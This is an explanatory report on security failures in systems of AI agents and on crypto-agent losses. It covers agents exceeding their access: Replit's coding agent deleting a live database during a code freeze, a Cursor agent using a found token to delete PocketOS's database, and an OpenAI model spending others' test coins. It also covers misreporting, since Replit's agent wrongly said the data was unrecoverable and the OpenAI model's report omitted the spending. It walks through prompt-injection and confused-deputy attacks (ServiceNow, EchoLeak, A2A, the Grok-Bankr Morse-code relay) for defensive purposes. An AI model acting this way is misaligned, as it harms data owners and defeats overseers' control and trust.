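For the open tier, Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first. They also recommend hard limits on how often an agent can act and how much it can spend.

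## How authority passes between company agents and where it fails

An attacker can misuse a company's agents without having an account there or an agent of their own. Sending text to an agent with few permissions may be enough, if that agent can ask a more trusted one to act. The trusted agent then receives a routine internal request, with no sign that an outsider is behind it. Security specialists call a program that misuses its authority on an outsider's behalf a "confused deputy".

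### An invoice passes through three agents

A company might use three agents to pay its suppliers. An intake agent reads emailed invoices but cannot change supplier records or pay anyone. A records agent maintains the supplier records, including bank account details. A payments agent pays invoices of up to $10,000 if the bank account on the invoice matches the one on record.

A fraudster emails an $8,000 invoice in the name of a real supplier. The email gives a new bank account and claims that the finance manager has approved the change. The intake agent treats the claim as true and passes it on.

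| Hand-off | Identity: who seems to be asking | Purpose: what the request is for | Permission: what seems to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to intake agent | An outside address | Registering an invoice | The sender's claim of approval |
| Intake agent to records agent | The company's intake agent | Updating a supplier's details | The intake agent's report of approval |
| Records agent to payments agent | The company's records agent | Paying a known supplier | A matching account and an amount under the limit |

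No agent exceeds its permissions. The payments agent's check passes because the records agent has already changed the account that it checks against. Yang and colleagues explain that a chain like this can be unsafe even when every exchange in it is valid, because summaries and delegation can remove information that a later check needs. Here the outside address is lost at the first hand-off, and the last hand-off relies on a record that looks correct rather than on the manager's supposed approval.

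The company had divided the rights between three agents partly to prevent this kind of fraud. But the intake agent can also trigger any action that the other agents will take at its request.

### ServiceNow's agents recruit one another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT requests and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can find each other and share a task even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, showed in 2025 how an attacker could exploit this feature.

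In a test of ServiceNow's agents, Costello created a user who could file support tickets but not read other people's, and planted instructions in one of that user's tickets. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the planted text led it to ask a second agent, which could edit records, for help. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the first ticket, where that user could read them. In other tests, agents gave a malicious user administrator rights or emailed records to an outsider. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on but did not stop the attacks.

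The agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the task, although a user with far fewer rights had written the instructions. The attack also depended on four conditions:

- The language model supported agent discovery, as both of the available models did.
- The agents belonged to the same team. ServiceNow grouped them automatically when a company deployed them to the same chat channel.
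- Other agents could discover them, which was the default after publication.
- Their tools could act without a person's approval.

ServiceNow told Costello that this behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". Each customer has to find and change an unsafe setting, whereas a supplier can patch a bug for everyone. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for such attacks, so it has an interest in publicising them, but ServiceNow's confirmation makes the technical finding credible. AppOmni demonstrated the weakness and reports no victims.

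ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, describes two relevant controls. The first blocks access to any agent that has no explicit access rule. It is on by default in new installations, but customers who upgrade an old installation have to turn it on themselves. It would not have stopped Costello's attack, because the administrator was allowed to use the agents. The second control limits which of a user's rights an agent inherits. It could prevent a ticket agent from handing out administrator rights, but an agent that edits tickets would still need access to them.

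Companies can also give an agent a fixed identity with its own rights. ServiceNow notes that such an agent can complete a task for a user who lacks the rights to do it. This is useful for tasks such as password resets, but the agent could become another confused deputy if it does not check what the user is allowed to request.

### An investment assistant and a hostile partner

In May 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested whether such weaknesses come from the framework used to build the agents. It built the same investment assistant in CrewAI and AutoGen, two open-source frameworks for teams of agents. An orchestrator passed requests to a news agent and to a stock agent that could trade and run code.

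Nine kinds of attack worked against the assistant, exposing the agents' instructions, cloud credentials and other customers' transactions, among other things. Customers could talk only to the orchestrator, but it forwarded malicious requests to the other agents. Unit 42 blames insecure design and poorly configured tools, and says neither framework is itself vulnerable.

In one attack, a customer asked for a transaction by its number, and the tool returned another customer's record because it did not check who owned the transaction. A filter for malicious prompts would not catch this, because the request contained no suspicious text. The tool's code needs to check ownership, which requires the system to pass the customer's identity to the tool along with the request.

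In October 2025, Unit 42 examined agents that communicate through A2A, a protocol for linking agents from different suppliers. A financial assistant asked an outside research assistant for market news, but the research assistant was malicious and sent other messages before delivering the news. In one test, its questions led the financial assistant to reveal its own instructions, tools and conversation with the user. In another, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not ordered. In an ordinary chat product, the user would probably have seen only the news summary.

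This attack works only if the victim's agent connects to a hostile agent and can take sensitive actions without approval. Unit 42 had not seen the attack outside its tests and found no flaw in A2A itself. It recommends signed agent cards, which prevent impersonation but do not help if an attacker takes over a trusted partner. It also suggests that software compare each incoming instruction with the user's original request and end the session if they diverge. This could catch an instruction to buy shares when the user asked only for news. It would be less useful against questions that sound relevant to the task, and Unit 42 reports no test of how well it works.

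### EchoLeak needed only one agent

A single agent can be a confused deputy if it reads both strangers' messages and confidential files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and named it EchoLeak.

The attacker only had to email an employee, who did not need to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow its hidden instructions and send internal data to the attacker. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) attributes the leak partly to the way Copilot mixed outside content with internal documents. As a result, Copilot carried out the attacker's instructions with the employee's access. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside content separate from internal documents and making access depend on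 where an instruction came from.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure. Its customers did not have to do anything, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. ServiceNow's customers had to review their own settings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

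Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The product was real and widely used, but the only known attacks were carried out by researchers, and Microsoft knew of no customer who had been attacked. EchoLeak is therefore only a demonstrated weakness, however severe.

### Microsoft's revised list of failures

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a list of the ways agents fail. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes seven categories the team added in June 2026, based on a year of tests against deployed systems.

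| New category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | An outside plugin or tool description contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour. |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to fit the task steer the agent towards a different goal. |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the orchestrator does not check. |
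| Visual attack | Text or images that look harmless to people mislead an agent that operates a screen. |
| Session contamination | Information planted early in a long session distorts later steps. |
| MCP and plugin abuse | A malicious tool server exploits the agent's trust in its tools, for example by overriding a trusted server. |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules, which helps an attacker plan. |

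Inter-agent trust escalation is the closest match to the invoice fraud, but in the fraud the intake agent repeats a stranger's false claim of approval rather than lying about its own identity or permissions. The records agent could therefore correctly verify that the message came from the intake agent and still make the change.

The testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. They sent so many requests that people stopped reading them carefully, or divided a harmful action into steps that looked too minor to need review. Microsoft does not include trust between agents among its most frequent findings, and it does not give the number of tests or any success rates. Its list is therefore useful for deciding what to test, but it cannot show which failures are common.

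### Failures without an attacker

Company agents can also cause damage when everyone involved has good intentions. In an earlier report from the Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe six ways this can happen when one organisation controls every agent:

- One agent's error spreads to others.
- Messages lose information, or the receiving agent misinterprets them.
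- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents reinforce each other's mistakes instead of checking them.
- An agent relies on wrong assumptions about what another knows or will do.
- Agents pursue separate goals that produce a poor result overall.

A human resources agent might register a new employee, an IT agent might set up their access, and a finance agent might arrange their pay. If the first agent records the wrong job title, the employee could get both the wrong access and the wrong salary. The report analyses how such failures could arise but does not estimate how often they do.

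The best-documented losses involve a single agent with too much access. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code freeze", when Lemkin had ordered the agent not to change anything. The software did not enforce that order.

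The agent then reported that Lemkin could not restore the data, but he did. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's company, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The agent also generated an explanation that it had "panicked", but a model can generate such an explanation without any reliable record of why it acted.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, but the loss was temporary. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones and announced a mode that lets the agent plan without changing code.

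A similar case occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. A coding agent in the program Cursor was working on a test version of the software. It found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete PocketOS's live database at the hosting company Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page records disruption to PocketOS and its customers. Railway later recovered the data.

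### Nine agents and a shared duty

A team may also fail because each agent completes its own part and none takes responsibility for the whole. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it affects teams of agents with a common goal.

The researchers asked either one agent or a team of nine agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager agent gave one part of the work to each of eight coding agents, which could not message each other. Every agent in a team used the same Claude model. The researchers usually ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

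The agents had 400 synthetic patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the agents' programs on another 100, 28 of which described patients with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case of sepsis was fatal. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of the cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

No program could both catch 95 per cent of cases and stay within budget. Catching that many means treating at least 27 of the 100 patients, at an average cost of at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. The budget allows only 14 treatments, so a program that stays within it misses at least half the cases. The test therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

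Teams generally sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, a team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

The pattern reversed on a second task, where the agents had to recommend news articles that were popular but not false, and most of the popular articles were false. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's good result on its own, or in a team on one task, therefore poorly predicts how its teams will behave on another task.

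### Who tests the whole program?

To explain the sepsis results, Srinivasan and colleagues recorded whether any agent in a run tested the complete program, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. The researchers then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team remained after they accounted for these three behaviours:

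share explained = (original advantage − remaining advantage) / original advantage

The table shows the results across all five models, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught.

| Arrangement | Original advantage | Remaining advantage | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
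| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the safety document, a set of requirements, before dividing the work. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the program, but the researchers think it made the agents' decisions more cautious.

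The combination was the most reliable remedy. In the sepsis task, it brought every model's team back to the level of a single agent, and in the news task it brought all but Opus 4.6's team within a few points of that level. Group chats and mutual reviews were unreliable, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety was also unreliable.

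This is good evidence that how a company organises its agents affects safety, but weaker evidence that diffusion of responsibility is the cause. Another model, Sonnet 4.6, labelled the agents' behaviour from their transcripts, with access to each program's results. It had to support its labels with quotations, but the results could still have influenced them. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

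The study also covered only Claude models and tasks designed to have conflicting goals. In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. Teams using Opus 4.1 again did worse than a single agent, but did better than it when an independent ethics lead was added. For most of the other models, the gap between teams and a single agent was smaller even before the lead was added.

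### Which failures depend on interaction?

These cases play different roles in the four-way test, which asks what would happen without the link between the agents. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this directly by giving the same task to a single agent. The other classifications are inferences from how each system worked.

| Case | Status | Without the link | Role of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
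| ServiceNow | Demonstrated weakness | The agent that reads the ticket cannot edit records, so the copying fails. | Created by combination |
| Unit 42's investment assistant | Demonstrated weakness | One agent with the same tools would have most of the same flaws. | Mostly inherited |
| Unit 42's A2A sessions | Demonstrated weakness | The hostile agent loses its channel, but a planted web page might have a similar effect. | Inherited or amplified |
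| EchoLeak | Demonstrated weakness | There is no second agent. | None |
| Replit and PocketOS | Realised harm | There is no second agent in either reported deletion. | None |
| *Aligning AI Teams* | Demonstrated weakness | A single agent can still miss patients, but usually misses fewer. | Amplified |

The classification depends on what replaces the team. If one agent with both sets of rights replaced ServiceNow's two agents, the planted ticket might still work, in which case the failure would count as inherited. A company that wants to know whether agent discovery adds risk would learn more by removing the link between the agents and keeping their rights separate.

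In the A2A case, Unit 42 argues that a hostile agent is more dangerous than a hostile document because it can adapt its messages during the conversation. Unit 42 could have tested this by putting a fixed instruction in the news summary and comparing the results, but it reports no such test.

### Credentials that fit the task

The PocketOS deletion is the clearest evidence for using scoped credentials, which give access only to what a task requires. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or one environment within it, but the token the agent found covered the customer's whole account. A token for the test environment alone could not have deleted the live database, though a token for the whole project might have if the test and live databases were in the same project.

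Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, concedes that the company's design made it easy to create a token with too much access. The agent had also found the token by itself, so limiting the credentials that a user deliberately gives an agent is not enough. An agent can also use any other credential stored within its reach.

Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software, matching the delay it already had for deletions made by hand on its website. The delay limits the damage even if the token gives too much access. A company could likewise delay payments to a newly changed bank account, which would give the real supplier or the finance manager time to notice the fraud.

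Scoped credentials give less protection when one agent can use another's permissions indirectly. The intake agent had no permission to change bank details, but it could send a request to the records agent, which did. The company would also have to restrict which requests the records agent accepts from the intake agent.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that no person or agent can complete a sensitive task alone. In the invoice example, the company could require two independent sources to confirm a new bank account, such as the invoice and a call to the supplier's known telephone number. Two agents reading the same email would not be independent, even if they ran on different models.

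Costello recommends dividing ServiceNow agents into small teams, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot recruit one with powerful tools. The recommendation follows from how the attack worked, but AppOmni reports no trial of it. An attacker could still misuse any tools left within the team. Replit similarly separates test and live databases, so that an agent that makes a mistake in one cannot reach the other.

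The most reliable remedies in the sepsis experiment gave one agent permission to change the whole program, which would also make that agent an attractive target. A company could instead try a safety lead that can inspect everything and block a release but cannot edit the work. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that arrangement. They did test a rule that sent safety concerns to the manager, which could read the shared files but not edit them, and that rule was unreliable.

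### Approval that shows the real action

Requiring a person's approval can stop an attack even after every agent has accepted the request. Costello found that the ServiceNow attacks succeeded only when tools could run without supervision, and ServiceNow lets customers require human review before a tool runs. But Microsoft has found that attackers can often get past reviewers, so how a company asks for approval also matters.

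Unit 42 recommends asking for approval through a separate channel, such as a notification on the user's phone. Microsoft says ordinary software should write the request from the action itself, because a deceived agent may describe the action misleadingly. For example, a reviewer might quickly approve an agent's request to "Pay approved invoice from regular supplier", but would have a reason to stop if the software described the same payment as "Pay $8,000 to an account added today from an email".

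Microsoft also advises companies to ask for more approval when an action is hard to reverse, and to split a combined action into its parts before a person reviews it. It recommends watching for unusual numbers of approval requests, which could be a sign of an attempt to wear reviewers down. Microsoft publishes no figures on how much these measures help.

### Requests that keep their history

A traceable request carries a record of who started it, why, on whose authority and based on what information. Software has to attach this record and protect it from changes, because an agent that summarises an email can leave out the sender or misstate the approval.

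Microsoft recommends that every message between agents include an identity that the receiver can verify. This would stop an outsider from posing as the intake agent, but it would not stop the invoice fraud, because the real intake agent sends that request. The records agent's software would also need to detect that the new bank account came from an outside email and that there is no separate record of the finance manager's approval. It could then refuse the change without relying on a model to flag it as suspicious.

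There is little direct evidence that this works between agents. The closest evidence is Motwani's experiment with a single agent's memory, in which enforced labels on outside information stopped nearly all attacks.

Logs can help investigators even when they do not prevent an attack. ServiceNow records its agents' actions and the data they access, according to its *Agentic AI security and governance*. But a company's own monitoring may miss activity on a supplier's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Shadowleak, a demonstrated attack on ChatGPT's research agent through a flaw that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The agent sent the stolen data from the service itself, so the transfer might not have appeared in the records of the user's browser or the employer's computers.

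## What is known about reported losses by crypto agents

The blockchain shows that a crypto agent's money moved but not why, so the explanation often comes from the developer, who may prefer to blame an outsider or the AI.

### AIXBT and the intruder at the dashboard

AIXBT, the agent that posts trading ideas publicly, reportedly lost 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, on 18 March 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, an attacker got into the agent's dashboard at 2 a.m. UTC and queued two fraudulent prompts instructing it to transfer money from its wallet.

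The entry relies on a single news article, which cites an official report. The entry does not explain how the attacker got into the dashboard. Someone with access to the dashboard can give the agent orders directly, without having to trick it as a stranger posting on social media would. A model that obeyed such orders would have been working as designed, and a filter on messages from strangers would not have helped.

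It is also unclear whether a model made any decision. The language model may have read the queued text and chosen to make the transfer, or the dashboard may have passed the text straight to the software that moves the money. In the second case, the attacker used the agent's account without the model being involved. The blockchain record would look the same either way. The database automatically classified the main cause as human and intentional, which fits both versions.

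There is no sign that interaction between agents mattered. The database also lists Simulacrum, a trading platform that provided the wallet, among the systems involved, but an attacker who already controlled AIXBT did not need to exploit a weakness in its connection to Simulacrum. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), mistakenly calls the Simulacrum wallet a "simulation wallet", which could make readers think the ether was not real.

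### Lobstar Wilde gives away its tokens

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde lost its tokens without being hacked. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built it with OpenClaw as a personal experiment. On 20 February he gave it $50,000 in SOL and told it to make $1 million. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that Pash put less effort into guardrails than into giving the agent desires and autonomy.

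Strangers soon created a token, LOBSTAR, named after the agent, and gave the agent's wallet 5 per cent of the supply. The agent began sending small amounts of LOBSTAR to people who asked for help. On 22 February an X user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $300, for treatment. The agent sent him all its LOBSTAR, more than 52 million tokens.

Pash later published an explanation, which SolanaFloor summarises:

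1. The agent's session crashed because the name of a tool was too long.
2. The crash stopped the software from saving the recent conversation to memory.
3. After a restart, the agent still had its personality files and long-term notes, but no record of the tokens it already owned.
4. It bought a small amount of LOBSTAR to give away, then checked its balance.
5. It treated the whole balance as the new purchase and sent everything.

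ChainCatcher also reports a rival theory from an X user, who suspected that a misplaced decimal point caused the agent to send 52,439,283 tokens instead of about 52,439.

Pash's explanation fits the transfer better. A slip of three decimal places would have emptied the wallet only if the intended gift happened to be exactly a thousandth of the balance. The intended amount also has the same first five digits as the amount sent, which suggests that someone calculated it from the amount sent.

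Only Pash could see the logs, and some traders wondered whether the transfer was a publicity stunt, which cannot be determined from the ledger. Within 24 hours people had traded about $42 million of LOBSTAR, and by the end of the weekend trading fees and renewed interest had reportedly raised the value of the agent's wallet above $300,000.

If Pash's account is right, a model chose both the recipient and the amount, so this is a clearer case of agent error than AIXBT. It did not involve a second agent, and it was not really a prompt injection, since the user openly asked for money and the agent regularly gave it away. A fixed limit on each transfer would have prevented the loss, provided it covered LOBSTAR as well as SOL.

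### A quarter of a million dollars or $441,000?

News reports valued the lost tokens at either about $250,000 or about $441,000. Both figures are for the same number of tokens, so the difference comes from the price.

| Valuation | Total | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lower published value | $250,000 | $4,767 |
| Higher published value | $441,000 | $8,410 |
| What the recipient reportedly received | $40,000 | $763 |
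| Value when SolanaFloor published its article | almost $550,000 | about $10,500 |

Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* puts the tokens' value at $250,000 at the time of the transfer and says it later rose to more than $420,000. SolanaFloor gives $441,000 as the value at the time of the transfer, and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) uses the same figure. The lower figure is probably right for the time of the transfer, because it matches the agent's own post about the mistake, as reported in Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026). The higher figure seems to reflect the later rise in price.

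Both figures overstate what the tokens would have sold for. The recipient sold them all within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, which was 16 per cent of the lower figure. In a simple exchange pool like the one in the sandwich attack example, a seller receives such a small share of the tokens' quoted value only by selling about five times as many tokens as the pool holds. The agent would also have driven down the price if it had tried to sell them quickly.

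Pash wrote that the error cost real money, but the amount is hard to determine. According to ForkLog, the tokens were a gift from strangers, so he had not paid for them. The loss is more fairly described as about $250,000 on paper and $40,000 in cash than as a single number.

Customers of large brokerages could face similar errors, because Robinhood, Coinbase and three other companies launched trading agents in 2026. Finder reviewed the disclosures of all five and found that each company puts the risk of investment decisions on the customer. US insurance for brokerage accounts doesn't cover unwanted trades by an agent. Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, but nobody outside Pash's project can do this for Lobstar Wilde.

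### Grok passes an order to Bankr

The theft from a wallet linked to Grok is the best-documented loss in which interaction between agents played a part. Grok is xAI's chatbot and answers questions on X. Bankr, a separate trading agent, takes orders through posts on X and automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* together give the following account of the theft on 4 May 2026:

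1. The attacker sent a Bankr membership NFT to Grok's wallet, which unlocked Bankr's full set of transfer tools.
2. On X, the attacker asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it on to Bankr.
3. The translated message was an order to send tokens to the attacker's address.
4. Bankr accepted the order because it came from Grok's account, and transferred 3 billion DRB tokens on the Base network.
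5. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them.

Bankr correctly identified the order as coming from the account linked to the wallet, but a stranger had written it. In the invoice fraud described in the previous section, a trusted agent likewise relays an outsider's request. Neither the chatbot nor Bankr needed to malfunction in an obvious way, since translating Morse code is a harmless task for a chatbot and carrying out transfers is Bankr's job.

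Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said that an earlier version of the agent had ignored Grok's replies in order to prevent this kind of attack. The developers lost that safeguard when they rewrote the software, and have since added a stricter one.

This is close to testing what happens when the link between two agents is cut. With the block in place, Grok could still have translated the message, but Bankr would not have acted on it. If the attacker had sent the same order directly to Bankr, it would have come from an account with no authority over Grok's wallet. The failure therefore counts as one created by combining the two agents, although nobody has published a rerun of the attack with the block on.

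The transfer is public, and AMBCrypto reports that the attack did not involve a flaw in a smart contract. The explanation comes mainly from Bankr, which has an interest in pointing to Grok's mistake. But Bankr also admitted dropping its own safeguard, which makes its account more credible. Some details remain unclear. The attacker deleted the message, and Bankr says it does not hold the wallet's keys, but BeInCrypto reports that Bankr signed the transfer.

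The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives estimates of the loss ranging from $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto puts it at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer. Bankr says about 80 per cent of the funds have been returned. That would leave about $35,000 missing at BeInCrypto's valuation, though the price of the DRB token may have changed since. A group representing the token's community disputes Bankr's account and says the attacker offered to return the money only after members had found out his personal details.

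Who owned the money is less clear. According to Bankr, nobody at xAI administered the wallet, and whoever controls Grok's X account controls the funds. The AI Incident Database lists holders of DRB among those harmed, perhaps because a sudden sale of 3 billion tokens can lower the value of their holdings.

Bankr now lets users switch off actions triggered by replies on X. It also offers keys with limited permissions and can restrict access to approved internet addresses. Switching off reply-triggered actions is the most direct defence against this attack because it stops a public post from becoming a payment order, but it also removes the convenience that attracts people to Bankr.

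### The $45 million cascade

Company blogs report a much larger loss. Noda's *The $45M AI Agent Exploit That Changed DeFi Security Forever* describes an April 2026 attack on trading agents that relied on the same kind of price data. The attackers supposedly manipulated the prices of thinly traded tokens, knowing how the agents would respond. The first agent's trades then moved prices further and triggered other agents, which drained several exchange pools within minutes.

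If this happened, it would be by far the most important example of harm from interacting agents. But Noda does not name an agent, protocol, token, blockchain, transaction or victim, and no official account of the cause is known. The article's opening sentence attributes the loss to a single agent, but the article then describes several agents and outside attackers.

The lack of detail is a reason to doubt the reported $45 million loss, because a theft of that size is hard to hide on a public blockchain. It would have left many transfers, and the pools' other users would have noticed that their money was gone. The Grok theft was less than 0.5% as large, yet the public record of it includes a named address, the number of tokens and an explanation from the company involved.

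The amount is also large compared with what such agents are known to control. Among the ten projects in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, the largest known sum under management was Giza's $6.9 million in November 2025. A larger loss is still possible, because the money could have belonged to other users of the pools or the agents could have borrowed to trade. But the claim needs better evidence than a blog post.

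The mechanism Noda describes is broadly plausible, although language models' decisions vary more from run to run than Noda suggests. That does not show that the losses occurred. The article appears on the blog of BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain infrastructure for autonomous agents and so benefits from interest in the subject. The $45 million should not be included in any count of losses unless someone identifies the transactions.

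### Step Finance and the executives' devices

The same article attributes a real theft to AI. In January 2026, thieves took about $40 million from Step Finance, a service on Solana that let people track and manage crypto investments. Noda calls the theft an "AI-assisted breach" and says agents with excessive permissions transferred more than 261,000 SOL.

Step Finance's own explanation does not mention agents. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *$40 million worth of crypto stolen from Step Finance* (2026), the company said that thieves had drained its treasury on 31 January after its executives' devices were compromised. It said the attackers had used a well-known method but did not name it. Rekt's *Step Finance*, on a site that covers crypto thefts, concludes that someone tricked an executive with a phishing message. That is a reasonable guess, but the company's statement does not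 confirm it.

The blockchain record supports the company's account. CertiK, a blockchain security firm, reported that someone had transferred control of 261,854 staked SOL to a new wallet and then withdrawn the coins from staking. Transferring control requires the authority of the existing wallet, which a thief could get from a device that held its keys. Halborn, another security firm, likewise attributes the theft to weak protection of keys and signing devices rather than to a flaw in a smart contract, and suggests that keeping the keys offline might have prevented it.

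Noda's number closely matches CertiK's, so the article seems to describe the same transfers, but it gives them a different cause without evidence. The attackers could have used AI, for instance to write a convincing email, but that is very different from agents moving the money, and no known evidence supports either possibility. Noda also counts a $5 million theft from Makina Finance as an AI failure, arguing that it required reasoning across several protocols, but an attack's complexity does not show that an agent carried it out or fell for it.

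The published losses for Step Finance also differ, mostly because they cover different things. CertiK reported a loss of 261,854 SOL, worth about $28.9 million, and Halborn estimated roughly $30 million. The company's figure of $40 million covers its whole treasury. It recovered about $4.7 million.

Greig reports in *Crypto platform Step Finance shutting down after $40 million theft* that the company closed in February after the theft, having failed to find a buyer or new funding. It also shut down two related businesses, including SolanaFloor, the news site that had covered Lobstar Wilde. The theft caused large and well-documented harm, but there is no reason to count it as a loss caused by an AI agent.

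### OpenAI's agent and the test wallet

In one reported case, the developer had unusually good evidence of what the model did, but hardly any money was involved. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal research model that OpenAI asked on 26 June 2026 to update a crypto trading app. The model had to get the app running on the Sepolia test network and needed test coins to pay the network's fees. OpenAI had not given it any test coins, or permission to spend anyone else's.

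The model first tried to get free coins from developer services. When that failed, it wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases. A recovery phrase is a set of words that lets anyone who knows it spend a wallet's contents. The script found a wallet with enough test coins, and the model used them to finish the task. The model's final report left out the unauthorised spending.

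According to OpenAI's logs, the model's reasoning addressed whether it was allowed to use the wallet and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the coins had no cash value. OpenAI considers this reasoning the main risk, because the model relied on its own estimate of the harm instead of the owner's permission. The same reasoning could be expensive if a model applied it to real coins and underestimated their value.

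The headline's word "robbed" fairly describes the behaviour but is misleading about the loss, because the wallet's owner lost test coins with little real-world value. The model found a way around an obstacle by itself. No attacker had planted an instruction, and the report does not describe a second agent.

Unlike with AIXBT, where the value of the loss is known but the model's part in it is not, the logs here describe the model's actions in detail. The loss was trivial, but OpenAI discovered the spending only on 25 September, 91 days later, during an audit of earlier runs. A user who had read only the model's final report would not have known about the spending.

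OpenAI has since added protections to keep models off the internet in similar tests, and expanded its monitoring to alert security staff if a model goes online without permission. These measures would be harder to apply to a working trading agent than in a test, because the agent has to be online to trade.

### Malware posing as a trading agent

Some losses that victims blame on a trading agent may not involve one. Pogorelec (2026), in *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords*, reports that between April and June 2026 the computer company HP caught a campaign using a website that offered an agent that would supposedly trade crypto around the clock. The download contained malware called Needle Stealer.

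The program named "Trading Agent" in the download is a genuine Microsoft tool, and Windows trusts it because it carries Microsoft's signature. When it starts, it loads a malicious file stored next to it. That file runs Needle Stealer, which looks for seven browser wallets, including MetaMask and Phantom. The malware closes the browser and replaces the wallet it finds with a fake copy. When the victim next types the wallet's password, the copy sends it to the attacker, who can then take the funds.

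No language model makes a decision at any point, and the protections for agents would not help. A spending cap in an agent's signer does not stop a thief who has the password to the owner's own wallet. Pogorelec does not report the number of victims or the total amount stolen.

Victims could truthfully report installing an "AI trading agent" and losing their crypto the next day, and these losses could be wrongly recorded as caused by an agent. Only an examination of the computer, like the one HP carried out, would show that the agent had never existed.

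### How the cases compare

In the three cases where an AI agent appears to have sent real assets, the losses come to about $530,000 at the values reported for the time of transfer. This total counts Lobstar Wilde's tokens at $250,000 and does not subtract the money returned after the Grok theft. The two claims on Noda's blog add up to $85 million, about 160 times as much, so any estimate of losses by crypto agents depends mostly on whether they are included.

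| Case | Cause | Loss | Evidence | Role of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXBT, March 2025 | An intruder used the dashboard to order transfers | 55.5 ether, about $106,200 | One news article citing an official report; the model's part is unclear | None shown |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | The agent treated its whole balance as a small purchase | 52.4 million tokens, worth about $250,000 on paper and $40,000 when sold | Public transfer; cause explained by the agent's creator | None |
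| Grok and Bankr, May 2026 | Bankr obeyed an attacker's order that Grok had translated | 3 billion tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000; about 80% returned, according to Bankr | Public transfer; cause explained mainly by Bankr | Created by combination |
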